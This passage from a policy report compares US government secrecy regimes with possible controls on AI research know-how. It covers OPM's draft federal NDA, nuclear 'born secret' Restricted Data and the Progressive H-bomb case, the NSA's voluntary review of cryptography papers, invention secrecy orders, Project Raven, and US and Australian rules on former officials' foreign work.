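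Another provision, section 2302(b)(13), requires every federal NDA to state that it does not override employees' existing rights, including the right to report wrongdoing. The statement must mention reports both to an inspector general and to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates whistleblowers' complaints. PEER (2026), a group that supports public employees who report wrongdoing, found that OPM's version omitted the Special Counsel. The National Whistleblower Center (2026) also told OPM that the statement is mandatory. OPM could correct the omission in a few words, but the conflict over authorisation would remain.

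The objectors also worry that people who have already made a protected disclosure might be afraid to sign the form, because it warns that a false certification can lead to prosecution. This risk is more speculative, since the promises appear to concern future conduct, and OPM could remove it by stating that they do.

The whistleblower statute protects former federal employees less than current ones. It bars retaliation through personnel decisions, such as dismissal, but a former employee is more likely to face a lawsuit seeking royalties or an injunction. Former employees would therefore have to rely more on the First Amendment.

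### After the comment period

The comment period closed on 26 June. *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026) reports that OPM had received more than 30,000 comments. Opponents included 44 members of the House of Representatives and unions representing hundreds of thousands of federal workers.

In July OPM finalised the suitability rules without waiting for the NDA. It can now remove employees for violating or refusing to comply with an NDA, through a process that bypasses most of their appeal rights, according to Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026). If OPM completes the agreement, it will already have a way to enforce it.

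Two House Democrats from Virginia responded in August with the Federal Worker Protection Act. The bill would require every NDA to include a statement of whistleblower rights beside the signature line, and the Office of Special Counsel would have to approve each NDA before an agency used it. Employees punished over a protected disclosure could sue in federal district court without first going through administrative bodies, as they must now. The same month, the NSA's inspector general reported that most of that agency's NDAs did not adequately inform staff of their whistleblower rights, so the problem extends beyond OPM's draft.

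In November two more House Democrats introduced the No Disrupting Accountability Act, which would forbid the use of federal money to "develop, finalize, implement, administer or enforce" the agreement (Friedman, *House Democrats seek to block governmentwide NDA proposal*). OPM's agreement was still a proposal on 16 November, when Wagner reported on the bill in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *House Dems Ready a Plan to Undo DOGE's Damage* (2026). They would have to reintroduce the bill then, and Trump could veto it, but they could also try to attach the ban to a spending bill.

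### What an AI lab could learn from the draft

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, who used to work in venture capital and technology, defended the draft by comparing it with the private sector, where employees who handle sensitive information routinely sign confidentiality agreements. An AI lab that wanted to control what former researchers say about its unclassified work would face some of the same problems as OPM.

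If the government required lab staff to sign such an agreement, it could argue that a leaked training method would help a foreign military. That might be a better argument than OPM has for keeping office memos secret, but the government would still be asking a court to go further than *Marchetti* allowed.

Even for a lab acting alone, OPM's definition would be a poor model. Typical private NDAs cover trade secrets, intellectual property and other proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's NDAs for Federal Employees Would Hide Workplace Abuses* (2026). A promise that covers all non-public information, marked or not, would not help a researcher or a judge distinguish a protected algorithmic insight from ordinary skill. A list of specific techniques would be easier to follow, but the list itself would be valuable to a competitor. A broad promise could also discourage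 researchers from reporting safety problems, and the federal whistleblower statutes that limit OPM do not cover lab researchers.

The permission rule would be even less practical. A former civil servant who wants to publish an article can ask once and wait, but a researcher at a rival lab might need permission before answering a question in a meeting. The request would show the old lab what the new one was working on, and the old lab would also have a commercial reason to refuse.

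## Government secrecy over nuclear and cryptographic research

An AI researcher's secret is usually a technique, which, unlike the contents of a leaked government memo, somebody else can discover without seeing the original work. The US government has tried to keep techniques secret in two fields, nuclear weapons and cryptography (the science of making and breaking codes). Congress passed a law that covers even private discoveries about nuclear weapons, but it passed no such law for cryptography, so officials there had to rely largely on persuasion.

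### Secret from the moment of discovery

Nuclear secrecy began with the scientists. In April 1940, US physicists agreed among themselves not to publish papers that might help Germany, according to a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, Mark and Scher (2025) quote a historian's account of one withheld paper, which indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it.

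Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing anything on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on a subject could alert its rivals in the same way.

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have let basic nuclear science circulate freely and allowed restrictions only on techniques. His committee gave up this distinction in the spring of 1946, after revelations of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The committee also thought the Espionage Act protected technical information poorly. Its solution was a new legal category, Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept largely unchanged when it rewrote the act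 in 1954.

Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Ordinary classified information becomes secret when an official decides that it should, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody creates it, so people describe it as "born classified" or "born secret". Under 42 U.S.C. § 2162, it leaves the category only when officials determine that they can publish it "without undue risk".

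The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The ban does not depend on a job or a signed agreement, so it still binds a scientist who leaves a weapons laboratory, for as long as the information remains Restricted Data. It can also apply to a remark to a new colleague, which prepublication review would probably miss. But because of the condition about foreign advantage, an AI law with the same wording would apply much more clearly to a researcher who took a method to a foreign lab than to one who took it to an American rival.

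Restricted Data can include a private person's own discoveries. The Department of Energy, which now runs the nuclear weapons programme, has adopted a procedure for classifying them. Without one, a private scientist could break the law without any official having looked at the work. An older version of the department's rule, *Privately generated restricted data* in the Code of Federal Regulations, required the energy secretary or deputy secretary to make the classification decision personally and in writing, and the department to publish a notice. The current rule, in the online Code, the eCFR, also specifies how officials may classify privately generated information.

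### Changing jobs inside the nuclear complex

The 1954 act let private companies receive some Restricted Data if they accepted the government's classification and security rules. According to the PrivacyTools wiki, government scientists who work on nuclear matters have historically held a Q clearance, which gives access to this data. Scientists could therefore change employers without taking secrets out of the system. A weapons designer who moved to another laboratory or an approved contractor would have joined colleagues under the same clearance and law. The government had little reason to forbid such a move, though it could still limit which projects the designer saw.

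The laboratories also had less to lose than a company does when a scientist left for another laboratory. During the war, everybody on the atomic bomb project had to assign their inventions in the field to their government, and in 1979 the Department of Energy still regarded the wartime weapons inventions as unpatentable. Frontier AI labs compete, and an algorithmic insight is worth most to a lab while its rivals lack it. A single secrecy system covering all the labs might keep their methods from foreign governments, but it would not stop a researcher from taking them to a competitor unless it also kept each lab's secrets from the others.

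Scientists at nuclear weapons laboratories could be investigated for what they said outside them. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote three sworn statements for a 1979 court case about a magazine article. That December the laboratory began investigating whether he had mishandled classified information, including in one of the statements. By mid-January 1980, the energy department had reportedly declassified what he had disclosed. The laboratory's security manager reported that some people thought this made a prosecution harder to win.

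### The hydrogen bomb article

The case that DeWitt had joined began with an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the freelance writer Howard Morland wrote for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine maintained that all the information was already public. On 27 February 1979 its managing editor sent a copy to the energy department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, as Judge Robert Warren recounted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979).

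In *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column on media law, Goodale (1979) pointed out that, under its theory, the government had to prove only that the information fell within the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the act required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

Warren accepted that some of the material was public but found concepts in the article that he could not find elsewhere. He also thought Morland had needed considerable skill to pick out the relevant facts and guess correctly. He compared this to the work of a scientist who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. On this reasoning, a writer who never sees a secret document can produce a secret by combining public facts.

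The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Nobody could use it to build one in a basement, in the judge's view, because that takes large industrial facilities and a team of scientists. Only five countries had the weapon at the time, although the United States had first tested one about 26 years earlier. Much of the value of a leaked AI method also comes from showing a lab which approach works, so that it can skip the failed experiments.

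Warren thought the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were historical, and the government had not shown that publishing them would cause much more than embarrassment. This time the government could also rely on a specific statute. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He proposed mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists, but the two sides did not agree to it, and he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

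Warren's comparison is flawed because a judge who reasons this way will almost always side with the government if the feared disaster is large enough, however small the chance that one article causes it. Warren formally found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but he said only that the article "could" save some country some time, which falls well short of an immediate injury. Someone who believes advanced AI might kill everyone could make the same argument about a paper on training methods.

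### How the ban failed

The order also barred the editors from discussing the unpublished article. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that he could not discuss the article's contents, confirm or deny what other publications had printed, or offer any clues. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, searched public libraries and published his findings at the end of April.

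The defendants then asked Warren to lift the injunction. Their best evidence was two government reports on bomb design that officials had declassified by mistake. Both had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. The two sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the injunction in June, in a second opinion under the same title. Judge Warren relied on *Knopf*, the ruling about Victor Marchetti's CIA book, for the rule that only an official disclosure makes secret information public, and held that a release caused by a clerical error was not an official disclosure. Nobody could tell him whether foreign agents had read the reports before the library removed them. He dismissed Manning's articles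 as too vague and speculative to reveal the secret. *Knopf*, however, concerned former officials who had promised to keep secrets, and Morland and his editors had made no such promise.

By September, Charles Hansen, another private citizen, had disclosed the information in a letter to a senator. The government also obtained an order against a student publisher in Berkeley, but it could not sue every newspaper in time. Others printed the information, the government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine had been under court order for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. In a settlement the following year, the government agreed to release about 95 per cent of the secret court papers. Warren said the government would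 prosecute nobody over the case, but the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

The lawsuit may have done more than the article to confirm the secret. Government weapons experts normally refuse to comment on articles about bomb design, because even a denial helps readers sort good information from bad. To win the injunction, however, the defence secretary swore publicly that Morland had described the basic principles correctly "in general". Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government had itself released classified information in the case. The energy department then classified their letter and declassified it only the day before a congressional hearing on the subject.

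At that hearing, department officials argued that the law had worked because courts had granted the orders they asked for. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the law had not kept the information secret, and asked whether the threat of using it was the department's real weapon. The department's lawyer said this "may very well be true". No higher court reviewed Warren's ruling, so it has little force as a precedent, and the courts have not settled whether Congress can constitutionally make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are formed.

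### What the NSA feared from mathematicians

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing powerful new methods of encryption. This alarmed the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), a case study for the National Academies, reports that the agency worried foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their own codes were weak. The agency also worried that published research could expose weaknesses in American codes, which stay in use for decades. Some equipment then in service dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030.

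But secrecy could also harm national security. Banks and other businesses were starting to depend on electronic communications, and they needed strong encryption to keep out fraudsters and foreign saboteurs.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that papers at its upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the National Security Agency, whose director later denied trying to suppress the research. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing.

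The next year the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented and applied to patent. He risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he revealed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew both orders within months.

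In 1977, NSA officials also suggested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, that a presidential directive gave them control over all work on cryptography. When the NSF's staff said they had found no such directive, one of the NSA officials said that "they would have to get a law passed". The House Committee on Government Operations later looked for a legal basis for the agency's claims and found none. It also criticised the agency for telling authors that it preferred that they not publish but could not explain why.

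### The voluntary review scheme

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but decided against it. Its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge for themselves how much secrecy the agency needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if nobody forced them to.

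Under the scheme they recommended, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals did not have to comply, even after a review.

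Davida, a member, voted against the plan. He thought basic research would be hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. The mathematician Susan Landau also objected. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, she compared the agreement with the controls physicists had faced since Los Alamos and complained that mathematicians had been free of restraint until then.

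By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and considered only two a risk to national security. It resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The low number suggests that the agency saw little danger in most academic work, although authors who expected objections may not have submitted their papers. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through, and that journals were circulating manuscripts to other academics before it had finished reading them.

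Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself, so its reviewers could understand what they read. AI research is far larger, and no government agency is as close to the frontier labs' work as the NSA was to cryptography.

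### Why open research won

The NSA could ask researchers for restraint but had no general power to demand it, and it did not control their funding. In 1980 it told the NSF that publishing the results of research proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method, would harm national security. The NSA offered to discuss funding the work in the NSF's place, but the NSF funded both proposals. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. The NSA later started its own programme of grants for unclassified research.

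Growing commercial demand for encryption also brought more researchers into the field, which made an informal arrangement among a few colleagues harder to maintain. The government still had export rules, which it applied to technical information as well as equipment. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), it even used them to limit what scientists presented at open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

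Daniel Bernstein went to court to challenge the export rules, which required him to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal judge sided with him in 1996, accepting that software could be a form of speech. Mark and Scher warn that the case left no binding precedent, but they use it to predict how courts would treat AI. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government would find it hardest to restrict algorithmic insights, the secrets that researchers can most easily take to a new job.

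### Who may classify private research today

The current classification order normally excludes a private lab's own research because it covers only information that the government owns, produced or controls. An earlier version, issued by President Carter in 1978, explicitly barred officials from classifying private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it or the researcher had drawn on classified information from the government.

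A lab could give up some of that freedom by agreement. Officials could attach conditions to a government contract or grant, as the NSF did with Adleman. If the lab's staff received classified information for a joint project, their later work might contain some of it.

The government can restrict some wholly private inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law it used against Davida. When somebody applies for a patent, a defence agency may decide that disclosure would harm national security and have the Patent Office issue a secrecy order. The office then withholds the patent and restricts what the inventor may reveal. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has tracked these orders for years. According to its *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest type bans exports but allows disclosure for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest bans all disclosure and requires secure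 storage. FAS published the Patent Office figures below.

| Fiscal year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders in effect at the end of the year | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
| New orders | 45 | 61 | 87 | 125 | 356 |
| New orders on private inventors | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |

New secrecy orders rose sharply in 2024. Most came from the Navy and the Air Force, and none was imposed on the private inventors whom officials call "John Does". Inventors have a right to compensation, but in 1980 the House committee called it "more illusory than real". By then, inventors had filed just 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had denied ten. No court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

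An AI lab can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. The House committee recounted how a Navy lawyer in 1950 said he would give anybody a barrel of a special ship paint, because he doubted that they could work out the recipe in a reasonable time. He said a patent application for the same paint would need a secrecy order, since it "tells the complete story". Similarly, a lab that sells access to a model while keeping its training methods as trade secrets lets customers use the model without disclosing how it was made.

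Export controls are quicker to use. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the AI company Anthropic that it could not provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign persons, including its own foreign staff. In response, the company withdrew both models from all users, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The letter shows that officials can restrict access to private AI systems without classifying anything. But it covered access to finished models, and a rule against sharing with foreigners would not prevent an American researcher from describing a method to American colleagues at a rival lab.

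### What a law for AI methods would need

The government would need a new statute to classify AI methods that private labs develop for themselves. Mark and Scher argue that, under the major questions doctrine, courts would not let an agency take on so large a power without clear authority from Congress. They propose a statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify particular kinds of AI research, and publishing the classified research would carry penalties like those for other classified information.

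Congress would have to decide which methods to cover, and in 1946 it gave up trying to separate science from technique even for nuclear physics. A rule limited to "dangerous" methods would be hard to apply to AI, because a technique that makes a model better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into computers. Congress would also have to decide when secrecy begins. A method that became secret only when an official said so might spread before anybody had assessed it, but making every method secret from creation would force researchers to wait for permission to discuss harmless work. After the war, the nuclear authorities had to review hundreds of thousands of documents before releasing any of them. Mark and Scher acknowledge that government procedures may be too slow for AI.

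The constitutional problem is at least as serious. Mark and Scher conclude that a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think this may depend on whether it can persuade a judge of the dangers of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Warren's decision was controversial even though it concerned a weapon whose power nobody disputed. A judge considering a new training method would have much less evidence of danger. However, commercial research might receive weaker protection than academic work.

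A law could avoid some of these difficulties if labs consented to it. Congress could offer them something they want, such as government intelligence about foreign hackers, in exchange for accepting secrecy rules, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 offered companies access to nuclear technology. Staff who signed agreements to see that intelligence would be in a position closer to Frank Snepp's, but a lab that did not want the help could refuse.

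The effect of nuclear secrecy is also uncertain. Mark and Scher point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have one, but say that any contribution from secrecy may have been indirect. A bomb also requires scarce material and large factories, which published information cannot provide. They compare AI chips to that material. However, a rival frontier lab already has the chips, so a departing researcher's knowledge may be the only thing it lacks. Secrecy would then be more valuable than it was for the bomb, but a researcher could breach it in a single conversation.

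A more drastic proposal appears in a draft international treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The treaty's *Restricted Research* article, which also cites the Atomic Energy Act, would have governments place some work on AI algorithms and hardware in a controlled category and ban other work. An international secretariat could move the boundary as conditions changed. The nuclear laws kept weapons research secret but let it continue in government laboratories, whereas this treaty would stop some AI research everywhere.

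The main objections to such plans date back to the time of the Atomic Energy Act. The physicist Enrico Fermi warned after the war that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free. In 1946, a Senate committee accepted that other nations "can and will discover" the same facts, and that secrecy would protect the country only for a while. The committee supported Restricted Data anyway, because it thought a temporary advantage in nuclear weapons was worth having. When several labs may be close to discovering the same AI method, that advantage could end before the government finishes classifying it.

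In 2026 the US government was paying more attention to finished models than to research. *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering having AI models reviewed before release, with a role for the NSA. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the plan was arguably more intrusive than a similar Biden-era rule on sharing test results, which President Trump had called radical. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reported that officials came to favour a voluntary 30-day review of each model. This resembles the cryptographers' scheme, but the reviewers would examine a product instead of a paper, so they might learn what a model can do without learning how the lab trained it.

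## Limits on whom former intelligence and military staff may work for

Former intelligence officers can help a foreign government without publishing anything, so prepublication review will not stop them. They may not need to reveal a classified document if the new employer mainly wants their skills. The United States and Australia therefore restrict some jobs that people can take after sensitive government work. Both countries tightened their rules after other governments hired, or reportedly approached, their former staff.

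### How Project Raven changed employers

From about 2009, the American company CyberPoint sold cyber services to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Under one contract, codenamed Raven, it helped a UAE agency break into computers and phones to gather intelligence. Many of the Raven team had worked for US intelligence agencies.

The work was lawful because CyberPoint had licences from the State Department. Under US arms export rules, Americans need permission to give foreigners a "defense service", which can mean training them or helping them build and run a controlled system. As a condition of the last licence, CyberPoint and its UAE customers agreed not to target Americans.

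In late 2015 the UAE began moving its contracts to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor that did not know how to do this kind of hacking. DarkMatter acquired the expertise by hiring Raven's managers for more money, including Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. All three had served in the US military and held security clearances, and Baier and Adams had also worked in US intelligence. In January 2016 they started work for DarkMatter in the same building and at the same terminals as before. They later accepted this account under oath in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). The U.S. Department of State's *Administrative Debarment under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) names the two companies, which the agreement leaves unnamed.

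CyberPoint had told the men, in writing and in person, that its licence would not cover them at DarkMatter and that they would need their own. They did not apply for one or ask another lawyer. For about two months they kept working alongside some of their old CyberPoint colleagues. CyberPoint repeatedly told these colleagues not to share controlled information, but the DarkMatter managers got them to discuss it anyway, although some objected. A frontier AI lab faces a similar problem when part of a team leaves for a rival and those who stay keep talking to their former colleagues.

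The new team soon went beyond what it had done for CyberPoint. In 2016 DarkMatter paid an American company about $750,000 for software that could break into a smartphone without its owner clicking on anything. The version it bought alerted the phone's user and could not collect data by itself, so DarkMatter's staff built it into a working surveillance system. According to the U.S. Department of State, the systems the three men created gave users access to tens of millions of devices.

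### What the three men agreed to

In September 2021 the Justice Department charged the men with conspiring to break arms export laws and to commit computer fraud. It agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and then have the charges dismissed if the men met its conditions. They avoided a trial and prison. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* called them "mercenary hackers".

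Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1.685 million. The U.S. Department of Justice based the sums on what each had earned at DarkMatter, so the penalties resembled the forfeiture of Frank Snepp's royalties. Nobody else could pay the penalties for them without the prosecutors' consent.

For the three years, the men also needed prosecutors' approval for any paid work that involved hacking. This included speeches, memoirs and film deals on the subject, so it was a form of prepublication review. They had to give the FBI 30 days' notice before taking other work that would benefit a foreign government, and they had to disclose their tax returns and assets every year. They also gave up their US and UAE security clearances.

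The men promised never to hold a US clearance again, and never to work for the UAE's security services or for a company that hacks on those services' behalf. If one of them does such work after the three years, he must pay the US government everything he earns from it.

Because the clause forbids the job itself, a court would not have to work out how much of the pay came from a secret, as it would with a researcher's salary at a rival lab. But the three men accepted the clause to avoid prosecution, and an AI lab cannot put comparable pressure on a researcher who is leaving.

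*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) acknowledged that the settlement seemed to set a lenient precedent but argued that the Justice Department meant to use every available tool against this kind of work. Bobby Chesney, a law professor, called the case "a loud statement" in a SecurityWeek report. The fines alone are a weak deterrent, since a penalty based on earnings leaves the person about as well off as before he took the job. Losing a career in work that requires a security clearance probably deters people more, as does the chance that prosecutors will be stricter next time.

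In 2022, after the settlement, the State Department barred the men from arms exports for three years, and their eligibility would not return automatically. Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, also sued them and DarkMatter in a US court. *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Immergut, 2025) granted the motions only in part, according to FindLaw's *Alhathloul v. DarkMatter Group*.

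Prosecutors charged the men with an export offence, not with leaking classified information. To prove it, they needed to show that the men had agreed to provide a controlled service without a licence and knew they needed one. This is far easier than proving what somebody said in a meeting, and CyberPoint's written warnings were strong evidence of what the men knew.

### From a duty to report to a ban

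The export rules apply to Americans generally, but Congress also passed a law specifically for people who leave intelligence jobs, 50 U.S.C. 3073a. The first version, passed in December 2014, only required former staff to report their work. Those with access to sensitive compartmented information had to tell their old agency about any job with a foreign government for up to two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*.

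In early 2021 the CIA warned about foreign governments hiring former US intelligence officers. In March 2022, six months after the Project Raven settlement, Congress replaced the reporting law with one that also barred some foreign work for a limited time. Congress also asked the director of national intelligence to assess the arms export licensing rules, which suggests that lawmakers had the Project Raven case in mind. In December 2022 it made the bar permanent for six countries.

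The law now applies to people who have held a "covered intelligence position". The head of each agency decides which posts to include, based on how much access each gives to sensitive sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters. ODNI's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, a directive released in March 2023, tells agency heads to consider whether the post requires a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI, and whether that access is lasting or brief. A contractor or a soldier assigned to an intelligence agency can also hold a covered post.

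For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not do national security, intelligence, military or internal security work for any foreign government. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. It also covers work for companies, such as state-owned arms makers, that a foreign government controls or finances "in whole or in major part", according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title.

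The duty to report lasts longer than the 30-month bar. Former holders of covered posts must tell their old agency when they accept foreign security work, and again every year while they do it. Someone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the bar or fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. The agency must revoke the clearance of anyone who deliberately fails to report or makes a false report.

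Congress did not impose the new bars on people who had already left. The temporary bar applies to people in covered posts on or after 15 March 2022, and the permanent one started later, after agencies had issued new regulations. Agencies also had to give staff written notice and then between 30 and 60 days to avoid the permanent bar by opting out of a covered post. This lets employees choose before the restriction applies to them, though a mid-career officer who opts out may have to give up the work they are best at.

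### How an officer can get a waiver

An agency head can waive either bar for up to five years at a time, and can renew the waiver or revoke it with 60 days' notice. Time under a waiver does not count toward the 30 months. For example, an officer who waits six months and then receives a two-year waiver still has 24 months of the bar left when the waiver expires.

In December 2024, Congress made waivers easier to get. Under the 2023 directive, the director of national intelligence or a deputy decided each request. Applicants had to show that waiving the temporary bar was necessary to advance national security, or that refusing to waive the permanent bar would do grave damage to intelligence operations. Now the head of the applicant's old agency decides, and needs to find only that the waiver will not harm national security. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former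 DOE-IN Employees*, guidance for its former intelligence staff, already uses the new test.

The 2024 amendment also made clear that even direct employment by a foreign government is covered only if the work relates to security. For example, a former officer could teach history for a foreign education ministry. Anyone unsure about a job can ask the agency for a written opinion, but the agency does not have to give one. PolicyRisk's *Requirements for certain employment activities by former intelligence officers and employees*, a copy of the law from April 2026, lists no later amendments.

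Getting permission can still be slow. The ODNI directive set targets of 60 days for the agency's recommendation and another 60 for a decision by the director's office. Applicants could not appeal a refusal. Moving the decision to the agencies should remove one of these stages, but some employers will not hold a job open even for two months.

### Whether the law would have stopped Raven

The 30-month bar probably would not have stopped the three men from joining DarkMatter, even if it had existed at the time. Adams had worked at CyberPoint since 2010 and Baier since 2012, so by the end of 2015 both had apparently been out of US intelligence for more than 30 months. Gericke had never worked in US intelligence. The permanent bar would not have applied either, since the UAE is not one of the six countries it covers.

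The law might have made a difference earlier, because it covers services to a foreign government as well as direct employment. Someone who went straight from a covered post to CyberPoint's Raven team would have needed a waiver. The restriction period would have stopped running while the waiver was in force, and the person would have needed another waiver before joining DarkMatter.

The export rules worked better here because they never expire and apply even to people who have never worked in intelligence. They also regulate the service itself, so the men broke them by doing the same work for DarkMatter that had been legal at CyberPoint. But prosecutors acted nearly six years after the move, long after DarkMatter had acquired the team's expertise. If each man had filed an honest annual report, the government would have had an earlier chance to intervene.

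### Australia's foreign work permits

In late 2022, reports emerged that China was recruiting Western military pilots to train its forces. According to the law firm Thomson Geer, former members of the Australian Defence Force may have been among those approached. Australia's Department of Defence responded by reviewing its rules on work for foreign governments, and recommended strengthening them. The government introduced a bill to do so in September 2023, and it became law in April 2024.

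Secrecy promises are poorly suited to some transfers of knowledge, such as pilot training. An instructor can pass on habits and judgment without handing over a manual, and a court might struggle to separate classified tactics from general flying skill. The Parliament of Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024* (2024) avoids much of this problem by regulating the work itself. Certain former defence staff need a "foreign work authorisation" before they work for the military or a government body of a relevant foreign country. Other Australian citizens and permanent residents need one only to provide certain kinds of training, such as training in military tactics or in technology on Australia's list of controlled defence goods.

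Whether former Australian defence staff need permission depends on what they did in Defence, how long ago they left and what the new work involves. The University of Adelaide's *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* (2024) warns that foreign public universities count as government bodies. Former defence scientists may therefore need authorisation for an academic job abroad, while the US law would cover such a job only if the work related to security.

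Military Shop, an Australian retailer with a news blog, quoted Peter West, Defence's chief security officer, on how officials look at indirect employment. His example was a former serviceman who works for Boeing on a contract to train Indian pilots. The law would apply because India benefits, even though Boeing is an American company.

| | United States, 50 U.S.C. 3073a | Australia, 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
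| Who needs permission | People who have held designated intelligence posts, including contractors | Certain former defence staff. Other citizens and permanent residents need it for some military training |
| Which work | Security-related work for a foreign government, or for a body that it controls or mainly finances | For former staff, work for the military or a government body of a relevant foreign country |
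| How long | 30 months, or permanently for six countries | For former staff, it depends partly on the old job and the time since leaving |
| Permission | A waiver of up to five years, which the agency can renew or revoke | An authorisation, which may carry conditions |
| Maximum prison term | Five years | Twenty years |

Australia's law took effect on 6 May 2024, and people already in affected jobs had until 7 August to apply, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The offences do not apply to work done before the law existed. The maximum sentence is 20 years, four times the American maximum under section 3073a. Comparing only these two laws exaggerates the difference, because the Australian sentence can apply to people whose training of a foreign military would also be a crime under US export law.

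### How often governments refuse permission

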